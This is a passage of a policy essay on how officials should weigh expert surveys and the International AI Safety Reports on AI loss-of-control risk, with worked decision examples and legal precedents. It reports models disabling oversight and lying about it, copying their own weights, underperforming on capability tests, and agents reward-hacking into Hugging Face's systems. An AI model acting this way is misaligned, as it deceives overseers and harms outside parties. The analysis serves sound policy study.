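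Support for more safety research is also broad. In the newer AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus, who include employees of competing companies and of several governments, agreed on a detailed list of research topics. Bengio and colleagues write there that competitors often have a common interest in research on managing risks. That helps explain the agreement, since a company can support better tests without giving up any of its products.

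### Where they disagree

The middle half of the answers on likelihood in the newer AI Impacts survey ranged from 1% to 25%. Experts also disagree about whether anyone has described a believable route to extinction. In September 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome was the death of everyone on the planet. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, argued that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

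The argument is more useful when it concerns a particular mechanism. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Xing's point is about how hard the task is today, so tests of how much AI helps people with laboratory work would bear directly on it. Those tests could not show what the far more capable system that Larsen describes would do, since no such system exists.

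Experts' timelines depend heavily on the milestone they are asked about. Respondents to the newer AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098, and the organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that could outperform leading professionals in all mainly non-physical work, if it happens this century.

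Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said artificial general intelligence already exists. The sample is small, and the respondents may have had very different systems in mind.

There is some evidence that experts have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. This is a reason to doubt the panel's later dates for advanced AI, but it is not evidence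 about whether such systems would be dangerous.

Experts disagree most visibly about remedies when it comes to how fast AI should be developed. In the newer AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said faster global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower development would, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% wanted companies to slow work on the most advanced systems.

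Both the optimists and pessimists on the Institute's panel agreed that the risk would be considerably lower if AI improved more slowly and society had time to adapt. A researcher can accept this and still want faster progress because she expects it to bring new medicines or fears that a rival country will develop advanced AI first. Surveys of AI researchers cannot settle how to weigh these considerations against the danger, and machine-learning experts have no special authority on that question.

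Experts also disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Report leaves the choice to policymakers. The Delphi participants judged the general public and users of AI to be the most vulnerable to the risks, and assigned the most responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

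## What disagreement and changes of mind do to the expectation

A minister who has read the surveys still does not know how likely a catastrophe is. AI researchers and expert forecasters give estimates that differ several-fold, and nobody has shown her how to choose between them. Anderson advises suspending judgement in such cases, so the public can hardly insist that she believe either group. But she still has to decide what the government does, and when experts disagree she may gain a great deal by finding out who is right before she commits to a policy.

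### What it is worth to find out who is right

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harm would do 1,000 units of damage and that a precaution costing 20 units would halve its probability. One camp of experts puts the probability at 10% and the other puts it at 0.1%. If the worried camp is right, the expected harm is 100, so the precaution saves 50, a net gain of 30. If the sceptical camp is right, the expected harm is 1, so the precaution saves 0.5, a net loss of 19.5.

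An official who gives each camp even odds can expect the following gains:

| | Worried camp is right | Sceptical camp is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the precaution now | 30 | −19.5 | 5.25 |
| Find out who is right, then decide | 30 | 0 | 15 |

The inquiry is therefore worth up to 9.75, the difference between 15 and 5.25, because half the time it keeps her from taking a precaution that would have wasted 19.5.

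An inquiry into which experts are right has value only because they disagree. If they all agreed on 10%, she would take the precaution, and if they all agreed on 0.1%, she would do nothing. The inquiry would be worth nothing in either case. It would also be worth nothing if they all agreed on 5.05%, the average of the two camps' figures. Acting now would still gain her 5.25, but there would be no rival camp to rule out.

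Disagreement among experts does not always make further inquiry valuable. If a precaution costs 20 and halves the chance of losing 1,000, it is worth taking only when that chance is above 4%, since halving a 4% chance saves an expected 20. When some experts say 10% and others say 5%, both estimates give a policymaker reason to take the precaution, so she does not need to find out who is right. Before she pays for research, she should ask whether any likely result would change her decision.

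The example also applies to the bold sceptics' view that officials may ignore the subject. An official who gives the worried camp only one chance in ten of being right should not take the precaution now, because on average she would lose 14.55. But an inquiry is still worth 3 to her, because it has a one in ten chance of leading her to a gain of 30. She could justify ignoring the subject only if she were almost certain that the worried camp is wrong, or thought that an inquiry would cost too much or teach her nothing.

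### If the inquiry is imperfect or delay is costly

The figure of 9.75 is based on the assumptions that inquiry can settle the matter and that delay does no harm, and neither is true of AI. If the inquiry picked the right camp only 80% of the time, it would be worth 4.8. If it were right 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the official would take the precaution whatever the inquiry found. Even after a reassuring result, the worried camp would have a 40% chance of being right, which is just enough to make the precaution worth taking.

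There is reason to doubt that any inquiry could settle the whole question soon. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, who expected that answering one of their best questions would barely narrow their disagreement. But officials can investigate parts of the question separately. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

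Tests can measure what systems can do, and most leading developers now test for abilities that could undermine human control. How systems will tend to behave is harder to investigate. Bengio's 2025 Report describes mathematical models in which most goals give a sufficiently capable system a reason to evade its overseer, because the overseer might interfere. In one researcher's illustration, a system that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to make itself hard to switch off. According to the report, some of the key models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. Researchers can study which lessons systems actually draw, so this dispute may narrow.

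Governments partly decide the third matter, where people will deploy AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the danger depends on whether AI systems work with critical infrastructure, what they can access, and what they have permission to do. They list rules on access and permissions among the decisions policymakers face. A minister can't wait for experts to predict deployment if it depends on her own rules.

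Waiting is risky because the precaution may not work later. In the example, waiting remains the better choice until there is a 65% chance that the precaution will be useless by the end of the inquiry. However, the official can often start the precaution and the inquiry together. Suppose she pays for the precaution in ten yearly instalments of 2, the inquiry takes a year, and she can cancel if the sceptics turn out to be right. Acting immediately then gains her about 14 on average, almost as much as waiting would if the precaution were certain to still work after the inquiry. She doesn't have this option to cancel if the precaution is a law that is hard to repeal.

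### The evidence dilemma

In the 2025 Report, Bengio describes the evidence dilemma as a choice between early measures that may prove ineffective or unnecessary and delays that may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned governments in July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

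Some governments decide which safety rules apply to an AI model based on how much computing power was used to train it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. A training threshold that looked sensible when legislators chose it may therefore miss some of the most capable systems.

Waiting is most dangerous if AI improves extremely fast and if systems commonly behave well only while people are watching, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Bengio's contributors wrote in 2025 that under those conditions, officials who waited until the risk was clear might not have time to build the technical methods and institutions they needed. Reassuring test results would also be less reliable, so the official in the example would be relying on an inquiry that was wrong more often.

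Evidence arrives slowly for reasons that are only partly scientific. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they used, what safety problems they met, and how their models performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outside researchers can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A minister who says the evidence isn't available should therefore expect to be asked whether she tried to get it from the companies. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to require or encourage companies to disclose more, but it is too early to tell how useful this will be.

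Officials can also shorten the time between learning something and acting on it by deciding in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this general kind, which describe the safeguards they plan to add as their models become more capable. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well the frameworks work in practice, and nobody can yet say at what level of capability the danger of losing control would justify compulsory measures. The plans also rely on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

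### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government has to justify restricting people's freedom. On their view, if experts disagree about the danger, nobody has proved that AI will cause a catastrophe, so development continues. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence reverses this burden of proof. The ban it calls for would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus on safety, so disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place.

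Medicine already works somewhat like this, since a company must show that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it. But drug regulators decide based on trial results, without waiting for the whole field to agree. Consensus is a much stricter test, and Bommasani argues that AI researchers have no proper mechanism for forming one on policy. A determined minority, or a dispute about who counts as an expert, could prolong the ban indefinitely.

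Developers could not pass the test today either. Engineers in established industries such as aviation can often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Researchers are working on safety cases, which are meant to show with high confidence that a model is unlikely to subvert human control. If they succeed, officials will have definite evidence to examine. Until then the ban would have no foreseeable end, which some of its supporters may find acceptable.

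A weaker version of the reversed burden of proof already exists. According to Bengio's 2025 Report, some risk management frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons also treated a lack of proof as a reason for caution, though they still released the models.

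Under the signatories' rule, the official in the worked example would keep the precaution until the experts agree that it is unnecessary. If she gives the camps even odds, this is better than doing nothing. If she gives the worried camp one chance in ten, it leaves her 14.55 units worse off on average than doing nothing. The rule ignores how credible each camp is, so it suits cases where the harm is so great that credibility hardly matters. In the example, the harm would have to exceed 40,000 units. The precaution would then be justified even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%, and neither inquiry nor consensus would change what the official should do.

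Human extinction would surely be more than 40,000 times as bad as many small inconveniences, but Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager applies to this argument too. A ban on superintelligence might also do far more than 20 units of harm if such systems could have cured diseases. The signatories at least recognise that scientists have no special authority to weigh these harms, since their second condition is public support.

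Whether a government requires developers to prove safety or critics to prove danger, somebody has to produce evidence and an official has to be able to judge it. Developers may hold the evidence that critics need and have a commercial reason to withhold it. A minister who prefers to make critics prove danger should therefore seek powers to obtain that evidence, since critics may otherwise fail to prove a danger even if it is real.

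### How the Safety Reports changed in a year

The loss-of-control sections of the 2025 and 2026 Reports end with nearly the same message, that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain, although the evidence changed considerably between them. In January 2025 Bengio and his contributors reported "modest" progress towards abilities that could undermine control. Their examples came largely from tests of OpenAI's o1 model, in which evaluators found the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight.

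By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite a wider set of experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces). Some models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment.

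These results came from laboratory experiments, which researchers had often designed to encourage the behaviour. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still say that current systems could not cause a loss of control, and that the evidence does not show whether today's behaviour would carry over to more capable systems. They add that models that behave this way typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

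The description of expert opinion changed too. In 2025 the contributors described three groups of experts, who considered loss of control implausible, likely, or modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. In 2026 they described two, those who find it implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention because of its severity. Nothing in the 2026 section suggests that the experts who considered it likely had changed their minds, though a careless reader might conclude that. The writers may just have shortened the sentence.

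The 2026 writers also left some topics out on purpose. The 2025 section concentrated on AI systems that actively undermine control, but it also introduced "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking them. The 2026 section covers only the active kind, and the writers discuss some scenarios similar to the passive kind under risks to human autonomy. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the Report's scope to concentrate on the frontier of AI capabilities and leave broader harms to others, such as the UN panel.

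These omissions are not evidence that the problems have gone away. An official is still responsible for knowing about bias, and may have to return to the 2025 edition or look elsewhere. She also cannot rely on press coverage to tell her what changed. Computer Weekly reported that the 2026 edition covered AI's impact on the environment, but the edition lists that subject among those it left out.

### When a change in a forecast matters

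Experts' forecasts of catastrophe can change quickly, as when the median in the AI Impacts survey doubled, but their forecasts of AI progress have not converged. In 2025 Bengio's International AI Safety Report said progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and the range in the 2026 edition was just as wide.

In the worked example, a large change in a forecast can matter less than a small one. If the sceptics raised their figure tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the official would still take the precaution, and the inquiry would still be worth 7.5. If the worried camp halved its figure to 5%, she would stop taking the precaution, because it would lose her 7.25 on average. The worried camp's revision matters more because it brings its figure close to 4%, where the precaution breaks even.

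Officials who follow expert opinion should therefore estimate their own break-even point. Otherwise, a minister may react to every headline about a new survey, or overlook a small revision that ought to change her policy. She cannot calculate the point as precisely as in the example, but she can still tell that a ban needs a much higher probability to justify it than a measure that is cheap and easy to cancel, for which a low one is enough.

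Experts may change their minds without telling anyone. The 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence, and an official in 2026 can't tell from the list of signatories who would sign it again. She would need to ask them or read what they have written since. The Safety Reports are easier to follow because their writers revise them and explain what is new.

### What the escaped agents added

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could report that models had copied themselves or disabled oversight only in laboratory settings. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

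The July break-in also showed that a system can gain access nobody meant to give it. Bengio and colleagues treat access mainly as a decision people make when they deploy a system, such as whether to connect it to the internet. OpenAI had not deployed these agents and had tried to isolate them. Officials who thought safety rules could begin when a company releases a model now have a reason to look at what happens during testing.

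However, the agents' search for higher test scores was reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Researchers had described this behavior long before, and this case gives officials little evidence about whether a more capable system would try to escape human control permanently.

How far an official should change her mind depends on how surprising each camp would have found the event. Suppose the worried experts would have given such an incident a 60% chance of happening by now, and the sceptics 30%. An official who started at even odds should now think the worried camp twice as likely to be right as the sceptics. In the worked example, this would raise her gain from acting immediately from 5.25 to 13.5 and lower the value of further inquiry from 9.75 to 6.5. If both camps would have given the incident the same chance, she should not change her odds. Sceptics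 who say the break-in was an ordinary security failure are in effect arguing that they expected such things too, and she can check whether they said so beforehand.

The incidents also reached people the reports had not reached. A minister from a country that nominated nobody to the expert panel might say she had never heard of the Safety Reports, but by the autumn of 2026 she could hardly claim not to have heard of AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

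### When a report is too old to rely on

In Goldberg's example, the lawyer Minh had to check whether the law had changed, even though that area of law seldom changes. An official who deals with AI has much less excuse for not checking. The 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025, and Computer Weekly dates its publication to 3 February 2026, so its newest evidence was already about two months old when it appeared. By October 2026 that evidence was at least ten months old.

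Bengio (2025) warned officials in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, a short update from October 2025, that important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they wanted to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the report's standards.

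The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI. A second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). An official who still relied only on the January edition that December was ignoring the report's own chair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports, so officials in every UN member state will have newer material to check.

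Statements about what AI cannot yet do go out of date fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In the spring METR found that a new model could complete tasks that would take a person a little over three hours, with an 80% success rate. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is far larger than expected from the Report's trend of a doubling about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues also judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. A minister who relies on that judgement now has to ask whether it still holds.

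Other findings have held up. In 2024, 2025 and 2026, the reports' contributors found that experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, and that researchers could not fully explain how models produce their answers. An official who learned these two facts from the interim edition would not have been misled by them in 2026.

An old report can still show that an official had been warned about a danger, but it is poor evidence that the danger is small. The 2025 Report stated that experts agreed that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. A minister who quoted that sentence in late 2026 would be describing the systems of 2024. British ministers made a similar mistake with BSE, or mad cow disease, when they kept citing a reassuring report after the evidence had changed.

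A new warning can also go out of date. If tests in 2027 showed that developers had found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, a minister who still quoted the 2026 Report to justify expensive restrictions would be as much at fault as one who had ignored it.

A minister can't reasonably be expected to read every new paper, but she can ask her department to record which findings each of her decisions depends on and to tell her when one of them changes. If she has decided against a law because monitoring is likely to catch dangerous behaviour, her staff need to watch for cases where it did not, such as the July break-in. They should also check the findings again before a bill reaches a vote. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to pass while the best AI systems improve from month to month, so without this check legislators may rely on findings about models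 that nobody uses any more.

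## How courts and public inquiries have judged officials who had expert reports

No court or public inquiry seems to have decided yet what officials should have known about catastrophic risk from AI. But judges and inquiry chairs have often decided what officials should have learned from experts about other dangers, including a rubbish tip, climate change, AIDS, cattle disease and pandemics. These cases are the best guide to which expert documents have counted against a government and why, although in most of them the science was much firmer than it is for AI, and several of the judgements came after people had died.

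### The human-rights test

The closest legal equivalent of Goldberg's "should have known" comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court interprets the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights as obliging states to protect people from some dangers that others create. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police had ignored clear warnings. The judges said a state fails in this duty if its authorities "knew or ought to have known at the time" of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The family lost this part of the case because the judges did not think the police had ever had enough information to see that lives were in danger.

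The test covers what an authority "ought to have known", so refusing to look is no excuse. Judges may not rely on facts that came out only afterwards, because the test is limited to what the authority ought to have known "at the time".

The Court later applied the test to an expert report about a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned that methane from the tip could explode close to homes built there without permission. The methane exploded two years later, and 39 people died. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the judges held that the authorities had known or ought to have known of the danger. The Court reached a similar conclusion in *Budayeva v Russia* (2008). Officials in Tyrnauz had not repaired a damaged dam built to hold back mudslides, although the state institute that monitored the slopes had asked them to.

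In both cases experts had warned about a specific place, and the warning had reached officials who could act on it. The sections on loss of control in the AI reports describe a kind of danger but do not identify a particular company, model or year. An official who had received evaluation results showing that a model on sale gave novices reliable help with a deadly pathogen would fit the test much better than one who had received the full *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

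The word "immediate" would be less of an obstacle in an AI case than it sounds. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) explained that an immediate risk is one that directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm is decades away. The judges cited a Turkish case about pollution that might appear only after 20 to 50 years.

The requirement that a risk be "real" is harder to meet. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had to protect residents even though nobody could prove exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health. But nobody doubted that the dumping had happened or that such waste is dangerous, whereas some experts doubt that a danger of losing control of AI will ever arise.

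### Urgenda and the Dutch emissions target

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change. It won in 2015 and again in 2018, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal. The government had to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

The Dutch state accepted the climate science, so the judges did not have to decide whether ministers ought to have known about climate change. The state agreed that climate change posed a real threat to the lives and welfare of people in the Netherlands, and disputed only whether human rights law obliged it to act and how quickly. The Supreme Court therefore asked what the state had to do about a risk it admitted knowing about.

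The figure of 25% came from a scenario in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report of 2007. The scenario offered a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and under it developed countries as a group would cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. The state pointed out, correctly, that the scenario did not bind anyone. The judges responded by tracing what governments had done with it:

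- At the Bali climate conference in 2007, they referred to it when they accepted the need for deep cuts.
- At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries to raise their targets to match the range.
- At Durban in 2011, they stated it as an aim.
- At Doha, Warsaw, Lima and Paris, between 2012 and 2015, governments repeated the need for it.

These resolutions were not binding either, but judges who interpret the European Convention must take account of "common ground" among states, and they may find it in non-binding texts. The Dutch judges decided that scientists and governments agreed so widely on the range that the state owed its residents at least the lower end.

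The judges also held the government's own statements against it. In October 2009, when the Dutch target was 30%, a minister told parliament that a reduction of 25% to 40% was necessary "to stay on a credible track" towards the 2°C goal. After 2011 the government lowered its target to the 20% that the European Union had promised as a whole, but it never gave a scientific reason why a smaller cut was now enough. It said it would catch up after 2020, but the judges noted that each delay makes the later cuts larger, costlier and riskier. The state said little more about how it would manage those cuts than that there "are certainly possibilities".

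This supports part of the engagement view. The judges said that this government had not explained why departing from an expert scenario was responsible, but they did not say that a government may never depart from one. They quoted a European ruling against Georgia under which a state must use "detailed and rigorous data" to justify leaving some people to bear a heavy burden for everyone else.

The state also argued that the panel's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had replaced the earlier range because the new report contained no target for 2020. The judges disagreed, because the scientists had moved on to 2030 and later dates and governments had kept citing the old range. Many of the new scenarios also assumed removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technology that did not exist on that scale. By the same reasoning, an official could not treat a danger as withdrawn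 just because the 2026 AI report left it for others to cover.

The Netherlands met the target in 2020. It did not reach the same level in later years, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*.

A campaigner who wanted to bring such a case about AI would have no figure to enforce, because no AI report contains anything like the 25%. Governments at Bletchley agreed only that there was "potential" for catastrophic harm. The Dutch judges stressed that they could impose a specific obligation only in clear-cut cases, but also said that the state plainly could not "do nothing at all". Neither that part of their reasoning nor their use of the 2009 letter depends on a number. If a minister for AI told parliament that companies' tests had become unreliable, and two years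 later relied on those tests without saying what had changed, her own statement would be the best evidence against her.

### The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised the General Assembly on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The opinion is not binding, but all 15 judges supported it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that the judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with the climate panel's chair and eight other scientists before the hearings.

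The text, published by the United Nations, shows that the parties disagreed little about the facts. The judges relied mainly on the climate panel's reports because the participants agreed that these were the best available science. Russia, Kuwait, Iran and the United States took part, but even these large oil and gas producers did not offer the judges a rival account. Doing so would have been awkward, since governments had approved the panel's summaries for policymakers.

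The judges then explained that states must act with due diligence, which means making a serious effort with the means they have. The effort required depends on the level of scientific knowledge, the risk of harm, its urgency and the state's own circumstances. The judges wrote that the more probable and serious the harm, "the more demanding the required standard of conduct". They also counted "the need to acquire and analyse" scientific information among the factors. This is close to Vanderheiden's claim that states are responsible for finding things out, and rich states for finding out more.

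An older opinion may suit AI better, because it concerned an activity that scientists understood poorly. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. They said a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state that disregarded those risks would not meet this duty. Much of the evidence about loss of control consists of such indications, for example models that disable oversight in laboratory tests. But the tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the seabed, and no court seems to have extended the idea to AI.

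Governments also lack a source on AI that they all accept. The United States declined to back the 2026 report, and the UN's scientific panel has published only a preliminary one. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, so the panel is the most likely to become a source that states cannot credibly dispute. For now, a government in court could say it preferred other experts, and the judges would have to decide whether that preference was reasonable.

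### Mbeki, the Durban Declaration and silence in the party

From October 1999 to September 2000, Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, endorsed a small group of scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS and believed that antiretroviral drugs were toxic. He kept the drugs out of the public health system, a policy that lasted until 2004. The philosopher Katherine Furman, in *Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement in the Context of Evidence-Based Policy*, cites an estimate that the policy led to 171,000 avoidable infections and 343,000 deaths.

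In July 2000, shortly before an international AIDS conference in Durban, more than 5,000 people signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The declaration had several features that critics say the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk lacks: it summarised the evidence, it appeared in the journal *Nature*, its signatories had doctorates, medical degrees or the equivalent, and its organisers asked scientists who worked for companies not to sign. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, did not change his policy in response.

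Furman's charitable explanation is that Mbeki thought the denialists were genuine experts whom their colleagues had unfairly shut out, so he took a long list of names from the majority as evidence only that most experts held that view. He also believed that drug companies, aid organisations and campaigners had money at stake, and that racist ideas about African sexuality lay behind their views. This suspicion had a history, since the apartheid state had tried to develop biological weapons to use against the black population.

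Furman asks whether Mbeki was to blame for his ignorance. Ignorance excuses you if a freak chemical reaction turns your sugar into arsenic and you stir it into a guest's tea, but not if you had been keeping arsenic in the sugar bowl and forgot. People whose beliefs could lead them to harm others have to take precautions when they form those beliefs, such as asking questions and listening to those who disagree.

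Mbeki could not judge the science himself, so he had to decide which scientists to trust. Furman thinks he should have asked people as well informed as he was, much as a philosopher who knows nothing about cars might ask her colleagues to recommend a mechanic. For Mbeki, these were the other senior members of his party, the African National Congress. They had similar evidence, and he had no reason to suspect them of racism. But they said almost nothing, and commentators believe they disagreed with him and were afraid to say so.

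Silence usually suggests agreement, but if it always counted as agreement, a leader could excuse his ignorance by frightening people into silence. Furman compares this to the philosopher Thomas Kelly's example of a dictator who kills everyone who would have disagreed with him. The dictator could say that he had looked for objections and found none, but nobody would accept that excuse. She argues that a person in authority may have to watch for signs of suppression, such as silence where one would expect a debate, and that he is more to blame if he caused the fear himself.

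Her reading may be too charitable in one respect. Mbeki's presidential panel gave him contradictory advice because he had invited AIDS denialists to join it, so its disagreement was not evidence that the field was divided.

South African judges ruled on a related policy without having to judge Mbeki's state of mind. The government allowed only a few public hospitals and clinics to give nevirapine, which reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her baby at birth, saying it doubted the drug's safety and effectiveness. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the Constitutional Court noted that the World Health Organization had recommended the drug and that the country's own regulator had registered it, and ordered the government to lift the restrictions. As in the Netherlands, the government struggled to explain why it disagreed with its own institutions.

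It would be unfair to liken a minister to Mbeki because she doubts that people will lose control of AI. He rejected a finding that a vast body of research had confirmed, while she would be siding with respected researchers on an open question. But Furman's point about silence still applies to her. If her government has ridiculed the subject, officials who are worried about AI have good reason to keep quiet, so she cannot take their silence as a lack of concern. Likewise, a department head who is convinced that disaster is coming cannot assume that sceptics who have stopped speaking up now agree.

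### The BSE Inquiry

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess it. None of them specialised in diseases of this type. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, and added that if they were wrong the implications would be "extremely serious".

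For years ministers and officials repeated the reassurance without the warning. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might pass to other species more easily than people had hoped. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

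Lord Phillips, a senior judge, chaired a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. He concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers had believed the risk was remote. But they had treated the Southwood report as settled science when it gave a provisional opinion. In his view, the campaign of reassurance was a mistake that led the public to lose trust in later governments.

These officials would have met any test of notice, since they had the report and quoted it constantly. But they failed to keep track of how firmly its conclusions were stated and whether the evidence had changed. Phillips recommended that departments examine advisers' reasoning as well as their conclusions, which is much of what a minister for AI should do under the engagement view.

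The inquiry also found that the government weakened its precautions by keeping its doubts secret. In November 1989 ministers banned human food from containing the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, but they did not make clear to the public or to those enforcing the ban that it might save lives. Slaughterhouse staff who thought the rule was meant to calm consumers had little reason to apply it carefully. A government that quietly required AI companies to isolate their models while telling everyone there was nothing to worry about could expect engineers to be careless too.

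Unlike Southwood's report, the AI reports reach no reassuring conclusion overall. To find reassurance in them, an official would have to pick out a sentence, such as the finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control, and leave out the statements about future ones. A campaigner could just as easily make the opposite error by quoting the finding that AI-enabled biological attacks could emerge and omitting that researchers debate how likely they are.

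The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may turn out to resemble the discovery of the sick cat. It removed one reason for confidence, the belief that developers could reliably keep systems isolated during testing, but it did not show that the worst fear was right. Phillips's findings suggest that an official should have reconsidered that week whether her old advice still held.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

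Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. In her first report, in July 2024, she found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. Yet two coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks abroad, SARS in 2002 and 2003 and MERS from 2012. The government all but abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

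Hallett held both ministers and advisers responsible. Ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion or policy options, but they had also failed to challenge the advice they did receive. Advisers did not have enough freedom to express dissent, and "groupthink" often weakened their advice. In a later report in November 2025, she found that ministers had underestimated the threat in early 2020, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, and that this had delayed the response.

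So a minister with a one-sided briefing has only a partial excuse. She could not have known from her own expertise that a coronavirus was a likely cause of the next pandemic, but she could have asked, without scientific training, which diseases the strategy did not cover and whether any virologist thought it was wrong. To make such challenges routine, Hallett recommended "red teams", groups of outsiders who attack a plan's assumptions.

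A minister who has read the 2026 AI report is better placed than those ministers were, because the report sets out the disagreement about loss of control and she cannot say she was not told about it. But Hallett criticised the narrow range of policy options as well as of opinion, and the AI reports recommend no policies by design. Unless her own department supplies several options, she may have a balanced account of the danger but only one idea of how to respond.

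As with the influenza strategy, a government might also prepare thoroughly for criminals who use AI to make a pathogen and assume that the same measures would deal with an AI system that evades human control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against the criminals but do little to stop such a system. People outside the department have to be free to point out this kind of error.

### What made a report count

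No judge or inquiry chair in these cases condemned officials merely for taking one side in an unresolved scientific dispute. The Dutch government lost because it abandoned its own position without a scientific explanation, and British ministers went wrong over BSE by leaving a warning out of the advice they quoted. Officials can make either mistake even when experts disagree.

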